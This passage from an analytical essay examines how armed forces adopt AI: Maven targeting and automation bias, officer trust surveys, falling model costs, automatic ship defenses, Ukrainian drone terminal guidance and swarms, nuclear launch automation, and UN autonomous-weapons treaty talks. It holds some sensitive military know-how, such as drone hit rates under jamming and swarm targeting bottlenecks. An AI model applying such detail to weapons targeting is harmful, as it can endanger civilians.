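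In all of these accounts, someone failed to update the site's record, and the people checking the target missed the mistake. American bombers made similar errors before AI. But a staff that approves hundreds of targets a day has less time for each, and people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation, a habit researchers call automation bias. Fast targeting therefore makes good maps and careful reviewers more valuable, as Lindsay's argument implies, while staff cuts reduce the supply of both.

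Lindsay also predicted that enemies would attack the data that AI depends on. In the first days of the war, Iranian drones and missiles attacked commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Stanley. Iran may only have wanted to hurt its neighbors' economies, so the attacks are weak evidence for the prediction at most.

### Trust and informal adoption

Officers who distrust AI might not use it, whatever their service buys. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) surveyed officers at the army's and navy's war colleges in October 2023. Each officer read one of five descriptions of an AI system and rated their trust in it and support for it from one to five. Four descriptions specified whether the system made battlefield or strategic decisions and whether a person or a machine oversaw it. The fifth, a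 baseline, specified neither.

Officers' trust was lowest for strategic decisions under machine oversight, at 18.8 percent below the baseline. It was 10.5 percent below the baseline for strategic decisions under human oversight, the arrangement closest to a planning tool for senior commanders. Support was highest for battlefield systems under machine oversight, at about 6.5 percent above the baseline, although the officers trusted those systems less than they supported them.

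Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept weapons they dislike, and finds that those who feared falling behind other countries trusted AI more. The sample was not representative of American officers, and few of those surveyed could have used anything like the present version of Maven. Still, because support and trust differed, a forecaster who looked only at survey answers about trust might wrongly expect officers to reject a system they would support buying.

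Distrust could matter more after a military buys a system than before. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that soldiers bypass systems they do not trust. They criticize a Pentagon rule that calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release, because it leaves little time to learn how each one fails. On their view, rushing the purchase could prevent assimilation later.

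Units also adopt tools without permission. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, calls this shadow adoption and distinguishes it from official programs, trials in exercises and updates made during a war. Shadow adoption is good evidence of low substitutability, since soldiers probably wouldn't bother if their issued equipment did the job. But because it bypasses official doctrine, it is a poor guide to whether a tool fits that doctrine.

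Most of Kreps's examples do not involve AI, however. American soldiers bought civilian GPS receivers in the 1990s, and one soldier on exercise in the Pacific paired a reconnaissance drone with an attack drone without being told to. Ukrainian troops coordinated through WhatsApp and Telegram until the government banned Telegram on official devices in September 2024, fearing that Russia could use it to track them. Soldiers probably use public chatbots in similar ways, but nobody has published a count. An approved portal such as GenAI.mil may have made this less tempting by giving staff an alternative.

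### Israel, Ukraine and other forces

Israel adopted targeting software early and, like the United States, relies heavily on air strikes. Its Gospel and Lavender systems recommended targets in Gaza on a scale that Kreps calls unprecedented, and raised concerns about bias and mistaken identity. According to Tech Brew, a former chief of staff of the Israeli armed forces said that one system could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously. The two figures are hardly comparable, because the first is from wartime and the second from peacetime.

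The old figure suggests that Israel's air force had been short of targets rather than bombs, so software that adds targets to the list suited it. In the United States, where headquarters run operations across whole regions, officials emphasized combining data from many commands more. The two forces made broadly the same choice, as their similar ways of fighting would predict. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, an analysis from the British think tank RUSI, points out that AI-assisted targeting is not new in principle in either force and that its spread across office and combat systems is the more important change.

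Ukraine's best-known system, Delta, combines drone, satellite and other sensor data so that commanders can see the battle as it develops. Developers changed it while units were fighting, adding features such as automated target recognition within days. This quick adaptation fits a force whose small units invent many of their own tactics. India's army fielded Akashteer, a system for air defense, in 2024 before finishing the procedures for it.

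These differences are consistent with doctrinal fit, but the countries were also fighting different enemies with different budgets, and Delta has been acquiring the same target-recognition functions as Maven. Alliances also encourage countries to adopt similar systems. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026. Other NATO members already use it, so sharing data with allies may matter more to Poland than a close match with its own plans.

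### Falling costs and the life of a forecast

A judgment about substitutes for AI may stay valid for only a year, whereas one about substitutes for a tank gun could hold for decades. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

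Suppose that software can write a certain intelligence summary as well as a team of analysts but costs 50 times as much. The analysts are then a perfectly good substitute, and a forecaster would predict that the force will keep them. If the software's cost falls 13-fold a year, it will cost about four times as much as the team after one year and less than a third as much after two. The general formula for the number of years until the costs are equal is:

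Years to equal cost = ln(current cost ratio) ÷ ln(annual rate of decline)

For a ratio of 50 and a 13-fold decline, the answer is about a year and a half. Even the rate is uncertain. In Epoch AI's own example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell about 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. At the average rate, it would have fallen less than 50-fold. A forecast about AI therefore needs an expiry date as well as a deadline, and the forecaster should rate the substitutes again whenever a model's price or quality changes greatly.

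Military costs will probably fall more slowly than benchmark costs. The Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centers, and at the conference that Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that secure computing is very expensive. Cheaper models also do not reduce the cost of human review. If checking a summary takes a fifth of the time needed to write one, the software can save at most four-fifths of the staff's time, however cheap it becomes. Reviewing targets should take longer, because a missed error may kill children.

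Replacing one model with another has also proved difficult. From late 2024 Claude was the only leading language model on the Pentagon's classified networks. In early 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms allowing "any lawful use" because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed. Michael admitted that "it wasn't like I could just turn on a few" other models, because they needed so much work to fit into classified systems. A federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were illegal.

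By May the Pentagon had authorized eight suppliers for its most secret networks, up from one. A June court filing linked xAI's Grok to strikes on Iran, and eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* puts the number at 2,000. The government filed the statement to defend the power supply of an xAI data center, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance. Even so, switching models was difficult in February and seems to have become easier within months. The models are becoming interchangeable faster than Palantir's platform, which holds the data connections, is becoming replaceable. Transportation Command's data chief said there was little else like the platform on the market.

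### User counts and military benefit

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September. The number was doubling about every six months before January and took about eight months to double afterwards. These figures do not show an acceleration, although Mazol connected the latest growth with the war. Demand from headquarters was evidently strong before the war.

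GenAI.mil has spread further. Michael said that 80,000 Pentagon personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, calculates that the June figure is about 43 percent of the workforce and notes that the quality of the work remains unproven. Training, one of the usual signs of assimilation, has lagged behind access. In May the portal had 1.2 million users, but the Pentagon had trained just over 30,000 people to use it, or about one for every forty users.

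| Public figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| More than 100,000 Maven users | How often they use it, and for what |
| 1.5 million users of commercial AI tools | Whether the work is better |
| About 20 billion tokens on Maven's busiest day | Whether anyone needed the output |
| 20 people matching a staff of 2,000 | Whether they could do so against a capable enemy |
| 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | How many were the right targets, and what the strikes achieved |

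Maven's peak daily token count rose 4,425 percent during the war, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write. When the reporter asked what this activity had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran.

Claims about speed are also hard to assess. Stanley writes that Maven cut targeting times from days to seconds, and elsewhere that it cut the time to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours. Both may be true of different steps, but the statement defines neither step. Estimates of Maven's effect on the number of strikes also differ. CSIS describes the 1,000 targets of the first 24 hours as ten times what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry put the pace at a little more than twice that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion.

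Some outside experts think AI made a large difference. Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of that speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that people were wrong to conclude from the Pentagon's demonstration that AI was running the war. The two views are compatible, since software can speed up a campaign without directing it. But air forces bombed Iraq on a very large scale in 2003 without such software, so the volume of strikes alone does not prove Jones right.

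Better evidence would come from giving two similar staffs the same data and time, having one use Maven and the other use the older systems, and counting wrong targets as well as right ones. Including decoys, stale maps and a few civilian sites on former bases would test for the failure that mattered at Minab. The Pentagon set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry write that by mid-August it had missed that deadline and said nothing about the projects' status.

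## AI that acts without a human decision: autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

An autonomous weapon makes the decision that Maven leaves to an officer, so its main substitute is the person who would otherwise make it. That person is a poor substitute when they are too slow, too hard to reach or too scarce to do the job.

### Ship and missile defense

A missile flying a few meters above the sea stays below a warship's horizon until it is roughly 27 kilometers away. It covers that distance in about 90 seconds at just under the speed of sound, or about 30 seconds at three times the speed of sound. If a crew took 15 seconds to assess each missile and approve a shot, it could deal with six of the slower missiles or two of the faster ones.

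Two of the US Navy's defensive systems are autonomous weapons when they run in their automatic modes. The Phalanx, the Navy's last line of defense, is a radar-guided gun in service since 1980 that can find, track and fire at a missile by itself. It covers only the last mile or so, which even a slower missile crosses in about five seconds, so a sailor can switch the gun on or off but has no time to choose its targets. The Aegis system controls longer-range missiles on American cruisers and destroyers. In the most automatic of its several settings, it fires at anything that matches criteria the crew has entered in advance.

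In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew recognized the attack too late, and the ship's automatic gun, the Phalanx, was on standby. The sailors might have survived if the gun had been set to fire automatically, or if the watch had been more alert.

Automated weapons have also killed friendly forces. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the Patriot had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. But people also shoot down the wrong aircraft when they make the decision themselves. In 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its crew believed the aircraft was descending toward them,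 although the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded it climbing.

Armed forces kept their automatic defenses despite these disasters. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had them in 2015. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts such systems from the senior review it requires for many others, provided a person supervises them and they defend a base, ship or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These are roughly the attacks that come too fast or in too great a number for a human operator to handle.

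The two-factor hypothesis easily predicts this adoption, because navies already planned to shoot down missiles and nobody could do it by hand. But other explanations predict it too. The targets are mostly machines, there are few civilians near a warship at sea, and a gun that protects its own crew doesn't threaten officers' careers. Ship defense therefore can't show which of these conditions matters most.

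### Drones in Ukraine and the loss of the radio link

Most small attack drones in Ukraine have a pilot who watches the camera feed over a radio link and steers the drone into its target. The link tends to fail at the end of the flight, when the drone drops low, hills and buildings block the signal, and jamming from near the target is strongest. Even a skilled pilot who has flown the drone for ten kilometers may therefore be unable to steer it for the last few hundred meters.

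Terminal guidance is meant to cover that gap. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone then follows that part of the image until impact.

#### Hit rates

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60–80 percent of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. Jamming was only one of the causes. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

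The formula used earlier for guided bombs shows what this would mean for a unit that wants a 90 percent chance of at least one hit:

| Guidance | Chance that one drone hits | Drones needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot only, low estimate | 10 percent | 22 |
| Pilot only, high estimate | 20 percent | 11 |
| With autonomous navigation, low estimate | 70 percent | 2 |
| With autonomous navigation, high estimate | 80 percent | 2 |

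The calculation assumes that each drone's chance of hitting is independent of the others, which is doubtful because one jammer can stop several pilots in a row. The estimates also do not come from a trial in which the same crews attacked the same targets with and without the software.

The gain from terminal guidance software depends heavily on how often pilots hit their targets without it. An official of Brave1, Ukraine's defense technology agency, told Reuters in October 2024 that most drone units hit 30 to 50 percent of the time, while new pilots might manage only 10 percent. If the software raised the hit rate to 80 percent, new pilots would hit eight times as often, but most units would hit only about 1.6 to 2.7 times as often. Terminal guidance should therefore appeal most to units with inexperienced pilots or heavy jamming.

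#### Why the software spread slowly

Bondar's figures imply that Ukraine put the software on few of its drones, even though those hit rates would have justified putting it on every drone it could. In 2024 Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, out of roughly 2 million drones in all, or 0.5 percent. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. This was a large increase, but it would have equipped less than 2 percent of even the previous year's drones.

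Part of the reason is that there was another way to counter jamming. Some drones trail a thin fiber-optic cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Russian forces used such drones widely from 2024, and Ukraine followed. The spool adds weight, the cable can snag, and many early versions reached only 10 to 20 kilometers. Within that distance, however, the cable made a human pilot a good substitute for autonomous guidance again.

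An analyst who knew in 2023 that jamming would get worse might have predicted a rapid move to autonomy. Defining the missing capability as a link that survives jamming would have led the analyst to consider the cable as well. The cable was the simpler change because pilots could keep flying much as before and nobody had to trust new software. Terminal guidance should matter more for targets beyond the cable's reach and for fast ones that a pilot struggles to follow.

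In June 2025 Ukraine's security service used 117 drones to attack bombers at airfields deep inside Russia. Even at that distance, pilots flew the drones remotely through mobile phone networks. According to the service, software was a backup that could take over if the signal failed.

#### Drones that choose their own targets

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing such Russian weapons, and even if the drone can select targets by itself, it may not do so regularly.

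Attacks without a human decision still seem to be uncommon. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' view that drones able to strike independently have been used in select cases but not widely deployed. These activists want a treaty and have little reason to understate the danger, which makes their account more credible. A photo caption in Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes the ground robots in Ukraine as "firmly under human control".

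Ukraine has adopted software that completes an attack a person has started, so counting every drone with image-recognition software as an autonomous weapon would greatly overstate adoption. A pilot who has already found a tank gains little by letting the drone look for another. The search could also end disastrously, because both armies on the front use similar equipment and the drone might mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one.

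### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Armed forces have been slow to adopt uncrewed strike aircraft mainly because pilots could already fly those missions, and the services had good professional and practical reasons to let them continue. Jamming and speed have little to do with the delay.

The X-47B was a tailless jet that Northrop Grumman built for the US Navy to test whether an uncrewed aircraft could operate from a carrier. In July 2013 it landed on a carrier, one of the hardest tasks for a naval pilot, and in April 2015 it refueled in midair. It never carried weapons. Supporters wanted its successor to be a stealthy bomber with a much longer range than the navy's fighters, so that carriers could stay further from Chinese missiles.

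The navy first favored a surveillance aircraft with a limited ability to strike. In early 2016 the Pentagon replaced that plan with one for a tanker, and in 2018 Boeing won the contract for what became the MQ-25 Stingray. The technology had passed its main tests, but the navy chose to use it to refuel crewed fighters.

Pilot culture explains this choice well. A long-range bomber would have partly substituted for pilots by competing with fighter squadrons for missions and deck space, while a tanker complements pilots by making those squadrons more useful.

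The practical case for a tanker was also strong. Navy fighters were spending 20 to 30 percent of their flights refueling other aircraft, which wore them out on a task that doesn't need a fighter. A tanker was cheaper and less risky to develop than a stealthy bomber, and the navy was already buying the crewed F-35C for strikes. Navy leaders could have made the same decision for these reasons alone, without any attachment to pilots.

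#### Drones that fly with crewed fighters

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters, carrying missiles or sensors and taking risks that a pilot should not. In 2024 the air force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the first two designs, and both flew in 2025. It planned for about 1,000 aircraft, each at a fraction of a crewed fighter's price, and included an "F" for fighter in both prototypes' designations.

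A pilot nearby directs the drones, so they fit the service's identity as well as its mission. If pilot culture was the main obstacle to the bomber, air forces should accept the companion drone much more readily, and so far they seem to have.

However, too much changed between the two programs for a clean test. Flight software improved, the price of crewed fighters rose, and American planners came to expect heavy losses in a war with China. A force that expects to lose many aircraft has a stronger reason to want cheap ones, whatever its pilots think. The comparison also involves two services. The air force had left a joint program for uncrewed combat aircraft in 2006 and put its money into a new bomber, while the navy continued and produced the X-47B. Pilots' attitudes alone would not have been enough to predict that difference.

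Future budgets would better distinguish between the explanations. If an air force keeps buying companion drones even when that means giving up crewed squadrons, pilot culture is a weak constraint. If it cuts drones that have performed well before it cuts crewed squadrons, culture probably still matters. Flight tests and prototypes cannot settle the question, because the X-47B also did well in its tests.

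### Replicator and swarms

In August 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops with autonomous systems cheap enough to lose. She promised to field "multiple thousands" of them, in the air, at sea and elsewhere, within 18 to 24 months.

By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had reportedly received hundreds of systems. Some were unsuitable or unfinished, and software to coordinate drones from different manufacturers proved difficult to build. Reuters reported that month that during tests off California, one drone boat had stalled and another had run into it. A new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group later took over responsibility.

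Replicator is an unfavorable case for the two factors if a forecaster accepts the Pentagon's account of its needs. American plans for a war over Taiwan called for large numbers of expendable weapons, and existing ships and aircraft were too few and too expensive to serve as substitutes, so the two factors predict adoption. That prediction has not failed, because its ten-year deadline runs until 2033, but the Pentagon clearly missed its own deadline. The main constraints were organization and production rather than money, since about $1 billion over two years was a small sum for the Pentagon. This fits Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity better than it fits the two factors.

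The program may also have fit the services' doctrine less well than the announcements suggested. Hicks's office started it from above, and the services had to find uses, operators and maintenance crews for systems they had not always asked for. A drone with a range of 40 kilometers suits a front like Ukraine's but is much less useful in the western Pacific, where distances are far greater.

The next program, Drone Dominance, took its model more directly from Ukraine. In December 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth set out a plan to spend about $1 billion on small one-way attack drones in four rounds. The first round was to buy 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each, and the last round was to buy 150,000 at about $2,300 each. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* adds that the 2025 National Security Strategy promised American dominance in autonomous weapons. But most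 drones of this kind have a human pilot, so the number of drones is a poor measure of how many attacks proceed without a human decision.

#### Too few people

People might be unable to coordinate large numbers of drones. If each drone needs its own pilot, a force with 100 pilots can fly only 100 drones at once, however many it has bought. In a swarm, the drones share information and divide the work among themselves, so one crew can direct several.

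The Wall Street Journal described an early version in September 2025. A Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. A person approved the attack, and the drones worked out which would strike first. Three people could run an operation that would otherwise have taken nine.

Cutting a crew by two-thirds helps an army short of soldiers, but these swarms are still far smaller than the hundreds of drones that military concepts describe, and a person still approves the targets. Approval could become the bottleneck as swarms grow. Someone who needs 30 seconds to check a target can approve at most 120 in an hour, while a swarm of 500 drones might find 120 targets within minutes. A commander would then have to leave drones waiting, approve targets in groups, or let the software choose. Aegis crews already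 approve whole categories of target in advance, but there are many more things that software can mistake for a weapon in a village than on the open sea.

### Nuclear launch

#### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closer than any other country is known to have come to automating a nuclear launch. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the leadership. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes roughly this sequence:

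1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for the light, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If it had detected explosions and lost contact, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the officers launched, special rockets flew across the country and broadcast firing orders to the missiles below.

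Designers had also considered a fully automatic version without the officers, but the Soviet Union did not build it.

Perimeter replaced a human decision only when the people who would normally make it might be dead. It could also make a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation did not have to fire at the first report of an attack. The Soviet Union valued this benefit enough to automate nearly the whole launch chain, but it kept people at the last step.

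The United States had the same problem and solved it with more people. From 1961 to 1990 the air force kept a command plane airborne at all times, with a general aboard who could pass on launch orders if the headquarters on the ground were destroyed. American missile submarines were also hard to find and could retaliate days after an attack. With these substitutes, the United States would have gained little from a system like Perimeter.

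#### AI in warning and AI in the decision

Some nuclear command tasks are already more automated than others. Satellites and radars have detected missile launches automatically for decades, and computers turn their signals into warnings. Better image recognition could distinguish real launches from false alarms or track mobile launchers. The nuclear powers say they reserve the decision to fire for people.

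The distinction between automating warning and automating launch is useful but not absolute, because a machine that only provides warnings can still influence the decision to launch. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the false alarm. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, but if he had reported a real attack, his superiors might have acted differently.

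Rare events make this problem worse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, that a warning system detects 99.9 percent of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

0.999 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.09

Ten out of eleven alarms would be false, even though the system almost never makes a mistake on any given day. A person can use information from outside the system, as Petrov did. Software could in principle do this too, but no one has records of real nuclear attacks to train it on. In Lindsay's terms, the data are missing and the judgment is among the hardest in war.

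#### Low need or high fear

States may hold back from automating nuclear launch because they do not need it, or because they want it but are afraid of it. Both explanations fit the American record. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which leaves a president only minutes to decide, but that is far longer than the seconds available to a ship's crew. Submarines that can survive an attack make the decision less urgent. But a mistaken launch could kill millions of people, and no commander could call the missiles back.

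States with a stronger need for automation are more informative. The Soviet leadership feared that American missiles in Europe could kill it within minutes, and it automated more than the United States did, as the low-need explanation would predict. But it did not take the last step of removing the officers from the launch decision. This is better evidence that fear of an accidental war limits automation, because removing the officers would have made retaliation more certain but would also have allowed a faulty sensor to start a nuclear war.

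North Korea may have the strongest need for automatic nuclear launch, because its arsenal is small and its enemies might try to kill its leader first. It has also made the most automatic threat. A law it passed in 2022 says that if an attack endangers its nuclear command, a strike shall follow "automatically and immediately". The wording may refer to standing orders for officers rather than to a machine.

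Need therefore seems to explain how far states go toward automation, and fear seems to explain why they are reluctant to take the final step. This conclusion rests on very few cases, all surrounded by secrecy, but it suggests that restraint could weaken if the need for automation grew. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States should consider an automated response system, because faster and stealthier missiles were shrinking the time a president would have to decide. If new sensors also made submarines easy to find, the need would grow further while the danger of error stayed the same.

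#### What leaders have promised

Britain, France and the United States committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of nuclear decisions. Meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Russia was not part of that statement. The statement does not provide for inspections or restrict AI in warning, targeting or communications.

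Such a promise is by itself weak evidence of sacrifice, because a government that had no plan to automate the decision gives up little by making it. The American renunciation of biological weapons is similarly weak evidence. The promise may still be useful, because officials can cite it against anyone who later proposes to automate the decision.

Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader but vaguer understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He also described the agreement as covering "major military actions". Read literally, the first version would rule out a Phalanx in automatic mode, while the second would not cover it. Neither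 version mentions nuclear launch specifically. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but set out no steps for managing those risks, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The dialogue could give Russia a chance to make the promise the other four powers have made.

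Others want firmer rules. In a September 2025 report described by CIGI, a global commission of experts proposed that AI programs never be able to authorize nuclear strikes. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that some participants in a UN discussion in Geneva warned that building AI into nuclear command could cause escalation. This warning fits Petrov's case better than a ban on automated launch does, since the machine in 1983 could not launch missiles.

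### Treaty talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that produced the ban on blinding lasers. Its consensus rule lets any of the 128 members block a proposal. The 2021 review conference failed to agree on new law after Russia and the United States opposed it, according to Amnesty International UK. The next review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set a deadline of that year for starting treaty negotiations.

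On October 29, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The resolution asked only for "an instrument", which need not be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, and that count is a better measure of demand for new law.

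The conference started from a Peruvian ambassador's proposal for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a draft protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish within a year. Over the last day and night, the majority gave way in stages, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes:

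- On Friday afternoon, the text proposed negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law.
- By late that night, the protocol had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states considered negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided.
- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

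The final text of the UN arms conference gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons by consensus. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

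Accounts differ on how much the United States is to blame for the collapse of the UN talks on an autonomous weapons treaty. Løvold, in a newsletter of the pro-treaty group Lex International, blames both it and Russia. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes a Guardian report quoting diplomats who accused Russia of filibustering but thought American delegates were looking for a compromise. Both countries opposed a binding mandate, and either could have blocked one. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers the technology, while the United States preferred voluntary rules.

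#### Whether positions follow reliance

If states protect the weapons they depend on, the heaviest users of autonomy should oppose a treaty most strongly. The positions below come from the October vote and from Bot Mutiny's summary of the November conference.

| State | Use of autonomy or investment in it | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Automatic ship defenses for decades, large drone programs | Voted against negotiations |
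| Russia | Drones on a vast scale in Ukraine | Voted against, then refused to "negotiate" |
| Israel | Drones that find and attack radars by themselves | Voted against negotiations |
| Belarus | Little publicly known | Voted against negotiations |
| South Korea, Turkey | Armed sentry robots, attack drones for export | Resisted a binding law |
| China | Large investment in military AI | Supported or was willing to accept a protocol |
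| Ukraine | Terminal guidance in daily combat | Supported or was willing to accept a protocol |
| Brazil, Ireland | Little publicly known | Proposed quick negotiations |

Reliance predicts most of the table correctly but is wrong about Ukraine and China. Belarus probably votes with Russia for reasons unrelated to weapons. North Korea, the fifth state to vote no, is too secretive to classify.

Ukraine may see little to lose in supporting a treaty. People choose the targets for most of its drones, so a treaty that required human control might leave those drones legal. Ukraine also depends on European governments, several of which want new rules, and it could expect Russia to block any text that was too strict. Because a state gives up nothing by supporting a treaty that another state will veto, the consensus rule makes it hard to tell which of the 98 states would accept limits on their own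 weapons.

China's support for a ban depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. In earlier papers for these talks, it described the ones it considered unacceptable as lethal, fully independent of people throughout their use, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate and able to learn in ways people do not expect. A weapon would need all of these traits to fall into this category, and no army is likely to want one that it cannot stop, so China could accept a ban on the category without giving up anything it plans to use.

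Fear of what others will do also affects states' positions, whatever capabilities they already have. Newswav reports that the United States and China both declined to sign a declaration on military AI in 2026, which probably made other governments hesitate. Dutch Defense Minister Ruben Brekelmans called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", since each country would prefer limits for all but fears being the only one to obey them. Reciprocity predicted the use of gas better than doctrine and substitutability did, so it may also determine what happens to autonomous weapons.

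The content of a future agreement would be a better test than the votes. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restricting the rest. This roughly matches the distinction that substitutability implies between sentry guns and missile defenses. If the experts agree on binding limits by the end of 2028, the hypothesis predicts that the limits will exempt missile defenses and that any prohibition will apply to weapons aimed at people. An agreement that seriously restricted automatic ship defenses would be evidence against the hypothesis.
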